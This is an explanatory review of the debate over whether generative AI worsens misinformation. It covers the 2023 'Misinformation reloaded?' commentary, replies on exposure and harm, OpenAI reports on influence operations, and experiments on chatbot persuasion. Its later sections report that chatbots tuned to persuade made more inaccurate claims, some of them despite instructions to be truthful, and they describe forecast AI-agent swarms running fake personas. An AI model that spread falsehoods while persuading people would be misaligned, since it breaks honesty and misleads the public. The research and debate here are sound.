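# Replies to "Misinformation reloaded?" and the debate over AI-driven disinformation

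## The 2023 argument that the fears are overblown

For much of 2023, experts and newspapers warned that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, would swamp the public with misinformation. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread with the intent to deceive. In October, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied in *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, that the fears were overblown and that existing research pointed to modest effects at best. Some critics have since answered the article by name. Many others argue against a broader position, that misinformation of any kind matters less than people think. Altay and Mercier had defended a version of that position before ChatGPT existed.

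Felix Simon, the lead author, was then a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, working on AI and the news. Sacha Altay is a behavioral scientist at the University of Zurich who studies misinformation. Hugo Mercier is a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris whose 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* is about whom people trust and why. Undark's 2024 podcast episode *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* later paired Mercier with Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge social psychologist who disagrees with him.

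"Misinformation reloaded?" addressed severe warnings. Axios wrote in February 2023 that chatbots would trigger "the next misinformation nightmare". In May, a *New York Times* report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google included the worry that people would no longer be able to tell what is true. In September, the journalist Maria Ressa spoke of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". At Harvard that autumn, Nancy Gibbs, director of the Shorenstein Center on media and politics, predicted that 2024 would be remembered as the first AI election (Harvard Magazine, 2023).

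In Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation*, from July 2023, the University of Washington researcher Kate Starbird warned that generative AI produces plausible text with little regard for accuracy and lets propagandists tailor messages to narrow audiences at almost no cost. She also expected manipulators to plant material where AI models would absorb and repeat it.

Simon and colleagues divided the worries into four kinds: more misinformation, higher-quality misinformation, misinformation personalized to the reader, and accidental chatbot errors. They argued at length against the first three and mostly did not address the fourth.

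### Quantity

Generative AI makes false stories cheaper to produce, and many of the warnings assumed that the public would therefore believe more of them. Simon and colleagues thought this skipped a step, because people have to read the stories before they can believe them. They argued that extra supply raises consumption only if misinformation is scarce or if people want more of it than they can find, and they saw no sign of either. False stories already cost next to nothing to make, they are rarely behind a paywall, and many go unnoticed.

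"Misinformation reloaded?" argues that demand and attention limit how much misinformation people consume. The people who read a lot of it are a small, very active group who differ from others in their low trust in institutions and strong partisanship, not in their access to falsehoods. Similarly, anyone with an internet connection can find conspiracy theories, but they are more popular in countries with more corruption. Demand is also easy to satisfy, because a reader who wants a story that supports a particular narrative doesn't much care which story it is. And generative AI doesn't increase the number of things people can look at in a day.

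The demand argument works best for people who look for falsehoods, and less well for someone who opens a social media feed during a breaking event and comes across a fake picture. A related argument, which "Misinformation reloaded?" also draws on, addresses that case better. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is getting the material in front of people. Distribution costs far more than creation, and generative AI does not reduce the cost of distribution.

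Kapoor and Narayanan's main example was a hoax from spring 2023, when a Twitter account posted an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was poor (the bars of a fence blurred into each other), and the local fire department soon debunked it, but it caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. They argued that AI had little to do with this. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked, and anyone hoping to crash the market could have got a better fake by paying a digital artist for ten minutes of work. The hoax spread because the account had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organization, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers passed it on. They described AI's contribution as "a cost reduction, not new capabilities" in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, the summary on their own site.

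By the same reasoning, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI does worsen the harm from fake nudes and phone scams that use cloned voices, which can do damage even if they reach only one person. They cited an employee who transferred 220,000 euros because he believed his boss had authorized the payment. Their claim about disinformation holds as long as it is hard to reach people, and it would weaken if AI made that easier too.

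### Quality, and the 20-to-100 figure

A second set of warnings was that nobody would be able to tell deepfakes from the real thing. A deepfake is a realistic fake video, audio clip or image made with AI. Simon and colleagues answered that propagandists could already make convincing fakes with Photoshop but mostly didn't, possibly because polished fakes can look less authentic or be less fun to share. In 2023, cheapfakes gave fact-checkers more trouble than any other visual material. These are deceptions made without AI, such as a cropped image or an old photograph with a false caption.

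"Misinformation reloaded?" also argues that most people would never see any improvement AI made to misinformation, because they get their news from a handful of popular mainstream outlets and encounter little or no misinformation. Generative AI can help journalists do better work, too. Because misleading content is so rare, according to the paper, its appeal would have to increase by 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable content before AI shifted the balance toward misinformation.

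They credit the claim to an earlier paper by two of them with Alberto Acerbi. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, do not print that ratio in their main text. It appears to follow from their estimate that misinformation makes up 1 to 5 percent of the news people consume, and the derivation is short. Let *m* be the share of news reading that is false. Suppose false items become more appealing by a fraction *a*, and reliable items by a fraction *b*. Reading of false items then grows by *m* × *a*, and reading of reliable items by (1 − *m*) × *b*. Falsehood gains more than reliable news does only if

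*a* / *b* > (1 − *m*) / *m*

The right-hand side is 19 when *m* is 5 percent and 99 when *m* is 1 percent, or roughly 20 and 100.

In a hypothetical example, a person reads 100 news items, 1 of which is false. If AI makes false items twice as likely to be read and nothing else changes, the person reads 2 false items and 99 reliable ones, so the false share rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. False items would have to become 99 times as likely to be read to equal the reliable ones in number.

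This arithmetic is correct, and it counters the idea that a large increase in fakes must crowd out everything else. But the threshold marks the point where AI adds more false reading than reliable reading, and the false share starts rising well before that, as soon as *a* is larger than *b*. In the illustration, reliable news gains nothing, so any gain for falsehood crosses the threshold, and the amount of false reading doubles while false items still make up only about 2 percent of the total. Whether a doubling matters depends on how those items affect the people who read them, which the ratio doesn't measure.

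The ratio also depends heavily on *m*, misinformation's share of people's online news. Acerbi and colleagues collected estimates from 0.1 percent in the United Kingdom to 6 percent at the top of the American range, which would put the ratio between about 1,000 and about 16. Most of the large studies behind these numbers count a story as misinformation if it comes from an outlet with a record of publishing false, low-quality or hyperpartisan news. They leave out people's own posts, group chats and memes, and Acerbi and colleagues warned that the results may differ in the global south.

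Acerbi and colleagues built a simulation on those estimates in their 2022 paper. A thousand simulated people see news that is 5 percent misinformation, and on average they accept 60 percent of the reliable items and 30 percent of the false ones. Their "global information score" is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of false items accepted, as a percentage of all news. Acerbi and colleagues reported that cutting acceptance of misinformation from 30 percent to zero improved the score about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news from 60 to 61 percent. (The averages alone imply a rise of about 1.6 points rather than 1, but this does not change their conclusion.) The result held when they let misinformation reduce trust in reliable news, even when they made that effect a hundred times stronger than its opposite.

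They conceded that the model does not account for a single falsehood so damaging that even a few believers would be a disaster. They replied that every falsehood could be matched with a true item that counters it, so that believing the true one does as much good as believing the false one does harm, and that much misinformation seems to have had minimal effects anyway. This pairing requires the correction to exist in time and to reach the same person. Critics have strongly emphasized rare but serious harm.

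Simon and colleagues also discussed the liar's dividend under the heading of quality. This is the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, and realistic AI might make the excuse more believable. They accepted that there was limited evidence of the tactic working for politicians, but doubted that it needed AI. They pointed to Donald Trump, who had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape by 2017. They thought the success of a denial depends mostly on partisanship and how far people already trust the person making it.

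### Personalization

Personalization means fitting a message's content to what is known about its recipient. Microtargeting means using personal data to send different messages to different narrow groups or individuals. The 2023 argument depends on this distinction because generative AI helps campaigns write messages but does not change how they deliver them. A campaign with ten thousand versions of an advertisement still has to buy the space to show them. Simon and colleagues took this point from Kapoor and Narayanan.

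"Misinformation reloaded?" argues that personalized messages would probably have little effect even if they reached people. Studies of political microtargeting had found mostly limited effects, partly because many people ignore the messages, and results for advertisements matched to personality were mixed. The language models of 2023 also had no direct information about their users, which made it difficult to tailor messages to individuals. The argument reflects a general view, which owes much to Mercier's earlier work, that persuasion is difficult and political advertising does little, whether a person or a machine writes it.

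The point about delivery looks stronger than the point that models lacked information about users, which was true of products in 2023 but could change. "Misinformation reloaded?" acknowledged that personalized text had not been proven more persuasive than generic text, and the relevant experiments mostly came later.

### What the authors set aside

"Misinformation reloaded?" gave one paragraph to accidental errors by chatbots. Simon and colleagues thought these errors changed too quickly from one model to the next to assess, and they expected some of the tools to mislead people with poor online skills. But they saw no clear way for the mistakes of well-meaning users to spread and endanger society. They supposed that news publishers would mostly keep AI errors out of their own pages, though they admitted that some publishers might fail to.

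"Misinformation reloaded?" mentions relationships between people and chatbots only in a footnote. The footnote describes chatbots that pose as humans, befriend people on social media at scale, and then start feeding them misinformation. It calls this entirely speculative, and the paper does not discuss it further. That was a defensible choice in October 2023, but it left out the scenario in which the distribution argument is weakest, since a chatbot that already has someone's attention doesn't need to buy advertising space.

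"Misinformation reloaded?" drew most of its evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media and acknowledged that the harm could be greater elsewhere. It attributed the low level of misinformation in rich countries to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other experts, and called for their institutions to be strengthened. It also argued that exaggerating the threat can itself lower trust in accurate news and draw attention away from abuses such as nonconsensual pornography. In *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, a press release from 18 October, two weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Simon (2023) added that moral panics should not drive regulation.

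### From three arguments to six

In July 2025 Simon and Altay returned to the subject at greater length in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Don't Panic (Yet)* covers only elections in broadly democratic countries. Mercier, their co-author in 2023, is not an author of this paper, but they thank him in the acknowledgments for early guidance and comments.

The later paper keeps the 2023 article's three worries about quantity, quality and personalization and adds three more. The first is that voters will get their election information from chatbots, including chatbot errors, which the 2023 article had set aside. The second is that realistic fakes will leave people unsure what is real, and the paper now discusses the liar's dividend under this worry. The third is human–AI relationships, which the 2023 article mentioned only in a footnote.

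Simon and Altay later revised some of the 2023 arguments. "Misinformation reloaded?" had stressed that AI would help reliable news too. They now assumed that cheap, high-quality output would help producers of misinformation proportionally more because, unlike news organizations, they have no reputations to protect. They also conceded that propagandists might drop some of their cheapfakes once a convincing deepfake takes only minutes to make. Chatbots had also begun to remember their users, and experiments showed that models could guess a person's location or occupation from ordinary posts. Their case against fears about personalization therefore relied more on the difficulty campaigns would have in getting good data and delivering messages to their targets.

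Simon and Altay accepted that several tests had found chatbots giving inaccurate answers about elections. They compared these to the mistakes people hear from friends and colleagues all the time without changing their politics. The comparison is fair for a single wrong answer, but less comforting if the chatbot replaces time people would have spent with better sources, as Simon and Altay acknowledged in a footnote.

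Simon and Altay also doubted that relationships with chatbots would change people's politics much, because there is little evidence that people change their views much to match even a spouse's. But according to the research they cite, people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little for a spouse to change. A chatbot's users need not have chosen it for its politics. Simon and Altay could not rule out that an AI company might try to sway its users, though they expected that all but the subtlest attempts would be discovered and provoke a backlash.

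They granted that language models can be persuasive in experiments, but many of those experiments use forced exposure (participants are paid or required to read a message or talk to a chatbot), and they were unsure whether people would behave the same way outside the study. They judged that the evidence ruled out strong, measurable effects of AI on the elections of 2023 and 2024, but not subtler ones, which are harder to detect.

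## Replies on exposure, harm and trust

Simon and colleagues predicted modest effects from AI partly because they thought people see little misinformation and rarely act on it. Researchers have challenged both premises, mostly in arguments about misinformation in general. The fullest of these replies, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024), disputes the wider view that misinformation is not a significant problem for society. It argues against the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on important political or behavioral outcomes. Three of the same psychologists had made a similar case earlier that year in *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024), which cites the 2022 simulation by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier but not "Misinformation reloaded?".

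### How much people see

Some published estimates of exposure to fabricated news are low. In 2020 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and three colleagues calculated that it made up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet, including television. News of every kind made up at most 14.2 percent, so fabricated stories were about 1 percent of the news.

Ecker and colleagues reply that misinformation is not negligible if researchers define it in a reasonably inclusive way. The usual counts are narrow. Tay and colleagues point to a well-known study of Twitter during the 2016 American election, which counted only websites known to publish fabricated stories. That method leaves out true facts selected or slanted to mislead, as well as everything from respectable outlets. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gives the example of the most popular story on Facebook before the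 2020 election, which was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline did not mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

Tay and colleagues add that counting individual items misses stories that reach people secondhand. Someone can learn the gist of a conspiracy theory from a friend or a mainstream report without visiting the site that started it.

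Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, measured how much the definition matters for one topic. They reasoned that a post has a large effect only if many people see it and it changes their minds, so they estimated both. In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, they tested how vaccine headlines changed people's stated intention to get a COVID-19 shot. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook, and weighted each link's predicted effect by its views.

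According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, the headlines came from 130 stories and the Facebook links from January to March 2021. Content with false claims about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points. But the links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation drew only 8.7 million views, or 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. That is one view for every 27 of the roughly 233 million American users, and it lowered intentions by an average of 0.05 points per user. Vaccine-skeptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged did less damage per view, but they drew hundreds of millions of views and lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much. More than 50 million people saw one *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID shot.

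Allen roughly estimated in Penn Engineering that the unflagged stories may have put about 3 million people off vaccination. (Multiplying 2.28 percent by 233 million gives 5.3 million, so the estimate presumably allows for people who don't act on their intentions.) These figures are extrapolated from a survey in which participants read headlines, and nobody observed who went on to get a shot. Still, the gap is 46-fold, so the estimates could be far off without changing the ranking.

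The study supports the critics' argument about misinformation but weakens their argument about AI. It shows that a narrow definition can miss most of the harm, but also that the harmful material was largely true, often came from mainstream newsrooms, and did not depend on language models. Under a wider definition, more of the problem comes from journalists and politicians, and AI's share is probably smaller. Simon and Altay similarly think that in elections, politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more than AI.

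A wide definition does weaken the 20-to-100 figure, however, because that threshold depends on misinformation's share of what people read, which rises as the definition widens. For the flagged vaccine links alone, the threshold would be about 300. If the unflagged skeptical stories drew at least 200 million views, they made up at least 7 percent of the total, and the threshold drops to about 12 or lower. These estimates cover one topic over three months, and the lower one counts every vaccine-skeptical story as misleading, which is debatable.

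The two camps don't divide neatly over definitions, either. PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research* describes work in which Altay and a different set of colleagues defined misinformation broadly, as all misleading information regardless of intent, and still thought the alarm excessive.

The main evidence on the other side is a 2024 review in *Nature* by Ceren Budak and colleagues, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. It found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people with strong motives to look for it. Scientific American's *Combating misinformation runs deeper than swatting away fake news* pointed out that the same issue carried a commentary by Ecker and his co-authors arguing that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. The two pieces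 disagree less than they seem to. Watts is an author of both the Budak review and the vaccine study, and their findings are compatible because few people see outright fabrications, while many see misleading stories from ordinary sources.

Misinformation can also cause severe harm when average exposure to it is low. In India in 2018, false rumors about child kidnappers in WhatsApp groups incited at least 16 mob lynchings, which killed 29 people. The rumors were a tiny share of the media people in India consumed, and they spread in private group chats, which most studies of exposure cannot measure.

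### Whether it changes what people do

Altay and Mercier hold that misinformation is mostly a symptom, because people who already distrust institutions seek out falsehoods that suit them. Tay and colleagues call the choice between symptom and cause a false one, because symptoms can have effects of their own. They suggest imagining our world without any misinformation. If misinformation were merely a symptom, nothing else would change, which they find implausible. The belief that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, for example, would hardly have spread if the media had not given fraudulent research so much attention.

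They also argue that an outcome can have two causes. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, but we blame the match because oxygen is always there. Similarly, it may take both an existing distrust of scientists and someone saying a vaccine is dangerous to make a person reject it.

Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, answered Ecker and colleagues by name. They agree that misinformation should not be ignored and that it shapes the specific form of people's false beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they deny that it causes people to refuse vaccines. On their account, mistrust and polarization explain both why people accept the false claim and why they refuse vaccination. Without the autism claim, they argue, a mistrustful parent would still refuse but give a different reason.

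Both sides accept that misinformation changes beliefs, but they disagree about its effect on behavior. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes the effects on beliefs as typically very large and those on attitudes as considerably smaller. Similarly, Simon and Altay cite studies in which fact-checks reliably reduced false beliefs but hardly affected how people felt about a candidate or planned to vote.

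To separate the two accounts, researchers need to compare people whose exposure differs for reasons unrelated to their attitudes. Tay and colleagues cite a study that comes close. Cable companies assign Fox News different channel numbers across American localities, more or less at random, and the number affects how much people watch it. Simonov and colleagues used this variation and found that exposure to unreliable news reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Viewers did not choose the channel number, so mistrust alone cannot explain the result. The vaccine experiments also suggest that exposure has an effect, though they measured only intentions.

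This is good evidence against the strong form of the symptom view, at least for health, but much weaker evidence for the fears about AI. In the Fox News study, the influence came from a television channel whose loyal audience watched for hours and heard its messages repeated. An AI-generated picture from an unknown account has none of those advantages. It is also easier to persuade people about a new disease, on which most had no settled opinion in early 2020, than about a choice between two parties they have known all their lives.

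### Getting AI material in front of people

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that distribution is the expensive part of a disinformation campaign and that AI does not make it cheaper. OpenAI's early investigations supported this. Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for the company, said AI helped with volume and translation but not with the main challenge of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described an Iranian operation whose typical tweets drew 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI placed the operation in the lowest category of its impact scale.

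Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, think this will change. Their co-authors include Maria Ressa, who had warned of "tech-enabled Armageddon" before the 2023 article, and David Rand of the vaccine study. They describe "swarms" of AI agents that work together behind many fake personas and adapt to how people in a community behave.

If swarms worked, the distribution argument would not apply to them, because a crowd of personas inside a community can make a fringe opinion look popular without any one of them reaching a large audience. But this is a forecast, and the swarms would have to win and keep people's attention, which most human accounts fail to do. Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the ultimate impact of swarms is "not predetermined". A follow-up by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), *Automated Disinformation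 and Malicious AI Swarms*, discusses the risks for Africa, which the skeptics' evidence barely covers.

A more modest kind of operation has already tested the distribution argument. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns, one Iranian and one Russian, whose accounts the company had banned. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, most of them small or midsize, between July 2025 and October 2026. An article under a false name can be accurate, slanted or invented. A count of websites that publish fabricated news would miss nearly all of these articles.

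It is less clear how many people read the articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but follower counts don't measure readership. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) named two of the outlets. Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. The American site Daily Kos hosted another fake author, but in a community section where anyone can post without staff review. The same operation also produced social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that campaigns to place stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts.

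Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI did more than save the Iranians effort. It gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thought a similar operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. OpenAI, however, wrote that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

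Linvill's point exposes a weakness in the distribution argument. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the difficulty of making content as separate from the difficulty of distributing it. But an editor who accepts an article also supplies its audience, and good writing helps an unknown writer get accepted. When distribution depends on editors, making good writing easier to produce also makes distribution easier. This exception looks small so far. The operation placed six or seven articles a month, mostly in minor outlets, and there is no sign that they changed anyone's mind.

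The Russian campaign got further with less AI. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. A front organization posing as a research center recruited people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and produced much of its material themselves. NPR reported that one of the campaign's deceptions, involving schools in Peru, eventually provoked a public response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI thought this might be the widest-reaching operation it had come across. It also caught the operatives taking credit for events they had not caused, which is a reason to doubt any influence operation's account of its own success. However, OpenAI can only report on campaigns that used its products and that it detected.

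### Doubt without persuasion

AI could also do harm by making people stop believing what is real, even if no one believed a fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested one version of this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five survey experiments, they presented more than 15,000 American adults with real scandals involving politicians, followed by hypothetical responses from the politician involved. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician and worked better than apologizing or staying silent.

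This happened across partisan groups, which counts against the 2023 article's suggestion that the success of a denial depends mostly on partisanship and prior trust. The denials worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and they did not lower people's trust in the media in general. None of them needed AI to work, but AI could make denials of video more plausible, because video resists denial when people think it is hard to fake. These experiments could not test whether video will still resist denial once everyone has seen convincing AI video.

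Donald Trump used the excuse in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create a photograph of the crowd at her rally at a Detroit airport. He could make the claim without any deepfake existing, because AI could have produced such an image. Thousands of people had been there and journalists had filmed them, so the claim was easy to refute. A secret recording with one source and no other witnesses would be much harder to defend against the same accusation.

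Simon and Altay reply that realism matters less than people assume, because audiences judge content more by its source than by how real it looks. This is a good answer to the fear that perfect fakes will make all evidence worthless. Photographs and written text have long been easy to fake, and people have coped by asking who published them.

It doesn't cover the Harris photograph, though. Many of Trump's supporters trusted him as a source, and he called a real picture fake. Judging by source protects people only when the sources they trust are honest. It also leaves them exposed when someone else uses a trusted source's reputation, as the Iranian operators did each time an outlet ran one of their articles.

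Warnings can create doubt too, as the 2023 article argued. Tay and colleagues note that talk about misinformation can also reduce satisfaction with democracy. Simon and Altay cite a survey of eight countries in which 84 percent of people said they were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Far more people have evidently heard about the danger than have been taken in by a fake. This supports the skeptics' plea for calmer language, but it also means that distrust can be high even where exposure to fakes is low.

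Doubt of this kind would do a lot of damage according to the skeptics' own model, a simulation by Acerbi and colleagues. In it, a fall of less than two percentage points in acceptance of reliable news would do as much harm as all the misinformation the public believes. The simulation allowed for distrust that comes from misinformation, but a politician's denial or a steady supply of warnings can also lower trust among people who have never seen a fake.

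## Whether personalized messages and chatbots persuade more

"Misinformation reloaded?" argued in 2023 that personalized AI messages were unlikely to have much effect, because political persuasion rarely works for anyone. Arguments about this often mix up three claims: that AI-written text can change people's minds, that it works better when tailored to the reader, and that a conversation with a chatbot works better still. Experiments strongly support the claim about AI text, and there is now good evidence for the one about conversation. The evidence that tailoring helps is much weaker, though tailoring was one of the main worries in 2023.

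### Political persuasion without AI

Skeptics start with evidence that ordinary campaigns achieve little. Simon and Altay quote the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who pooled 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine more experiments themselves, and the average effect was again zero. Voters in a field experiment are going about their normal lives and can ignore a leaflet or an ad.

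One objection is that propaganda works by repetition. People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and AI makes it easy to repeat a claim in many variations. A trial by Aggarwal and colleagues, which Simon and Altay also cite, tested repetition in practice, with eight months of political ads on social media aimed at 2 million persuadable voters. The ads affected who voted only slightly, and much less than pundits often assume. The trial measured turnout rather than belief, so the repeated claims may still have come to feel true, even though they barely changed who voted.

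In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on what people knew about politics, how they felt about the candidates or whether they voted.

However, Kalla and Broockman also ran field experiments in which long doorstep conversations with canvassers did change people's attitudes durably, for example toward transgender people. Such conversations are slow and expensive for humans, but a chatbot can hold many at once.

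### Tailored messages

AI-written text can shift opinions in a survey. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 people in total and found that AI-written messages changed readers' attitudes, even on polarized policies such as an assault weapons ban. It is harder to show that tailoring messages to the reader makes them more persuasive.

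Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether personalized messages persuade more than generic ones. They asked participants for facts such as their age, gender and party, and gave these to GPT-4, which wrote each person a short message on one of four political issues. Other participants read a generic message or one tailored to the wrong attributes. Compared with a control group, the generic message moved opinion by 6.2 points, the tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. The difference between the generic and tailored messages could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't help either. On two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the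 generic ones.

Simon and Altay argue that campaigns have poor data about voters. The wrongly tailored messages had only half the effect of the generic one, so a campaign with an unreliable database might do better not to tailor at all.

A few months earlier, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) had reached the opposite conclusion. British participants completed a questionnaire on openness to experience, a personality trait, and rated how persuasive they found ten political ads. Some saw real Facebook ads, and others saw versions that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people with high or low openness. People rated an ad as slightly more persuasive when it matched their personality. The effect was clearest for the real ads, less than half as large for ChatGPT's versions, and not quite statistically significant for GPT-3's.

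The two studies disagree partly because Hackenburg and Margetts measured whether people's opinions changed, while Simchon and colleagues measured how persuasive people thought an ad was. Simchon and colleagues defended their choice by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41, which means the ratings account for only about 17 percent of the variation. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) say in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that perceived effectiveness rarely tracks actual effectiveness. People also tend to give higher ratings to messages they already agree with.

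The Simchon paper estimates that matching ads to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000 who saw them. Its simulation counted someone as persuaded if their rating of the ad passed the midpoint of a five-point scale, but someone can find an ad persuasive without changing how they vote.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz replied to Hackenburg and Margetts in a letter to *PNAS*, which had published the original study. They argued that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that tailoring them to simple demographics could be expected to produce a null result. In experiments with 1,788 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues had found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when it tailored them to psychological traits such as personality, ideology or moral values.

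In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result did not show that personalization could never work, and said they had never claimed otherwise. But they pointed out that demographics and party strongly shape people's politics, and that campaigns have this information, whereas psychological profiles are much harder to get. This seems right for campaigns, but a company that has stored months of someone's private chats might be able to build such a profile from them.

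### Conversations

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can respond to what a person says. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person online for about ten minutes. They randomly assigned each participant a topic and a side. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

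When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. This figure is a change in odds, not the share of people who changed their minds. In a simpler analysis, the gain was 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably better than a human, and human opponents did not benefit from having them. On topics where people tend to hold strong opinions, the estimated advantage of personalized GPT-4 was still large but too uncertain to be statistically significant.

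This result gives the most support to worries about personalization, but it rests on about 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, and the plausible range for the 81 percent figure is 26 to 161 percent. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Personalization added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. Some of these methods used quite detailed data, including participants' own explanations of their opinions, which partly answers Teeny and Matz.

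Conversation made a much bigger difference. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52 percent. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British estimate probably deserves more weight because that study is so large.

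Even a chatbot with no data about its user can answer the objections the user types in, so a conversation is already personalized in an ordinary sense. The 0.43 points measure only what the extra data added, not any benefit the chatbot gets from answering those objections. For a campaign, this makes voter databases less important and the chance to talk to voters more important.

### Persuasion and accuracy

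The British study also found that models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use storytelling or appeal to people's moral values. But the information became less accurate as models gave more of it. Raters judged 81 percent of all claims accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 to 62 percent when researchers told it to focus on facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot optimized for persuasion in every way they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

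The falsehoods don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. So a persuasive chatbot may spread misinformation as a side effect, even if its operator isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in experiments on real contests. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), participants talked to a model that argued for one side in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, or a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, conversations of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, more than video ads typically do. About a third of the effect remained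 over a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, noted that the effect was largest among people who had opposed the candidate, and when the chatbot discussed policies rather than personality.

The models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The journal's press release on Nature Asia pointed out that they did so despite instructions to be truthful. It also noted that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so voters might respond differently in a real campaign.

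### Newer models against human experts

The 2025 experiments used models that are now well out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had found models and ads about equally persuasive.

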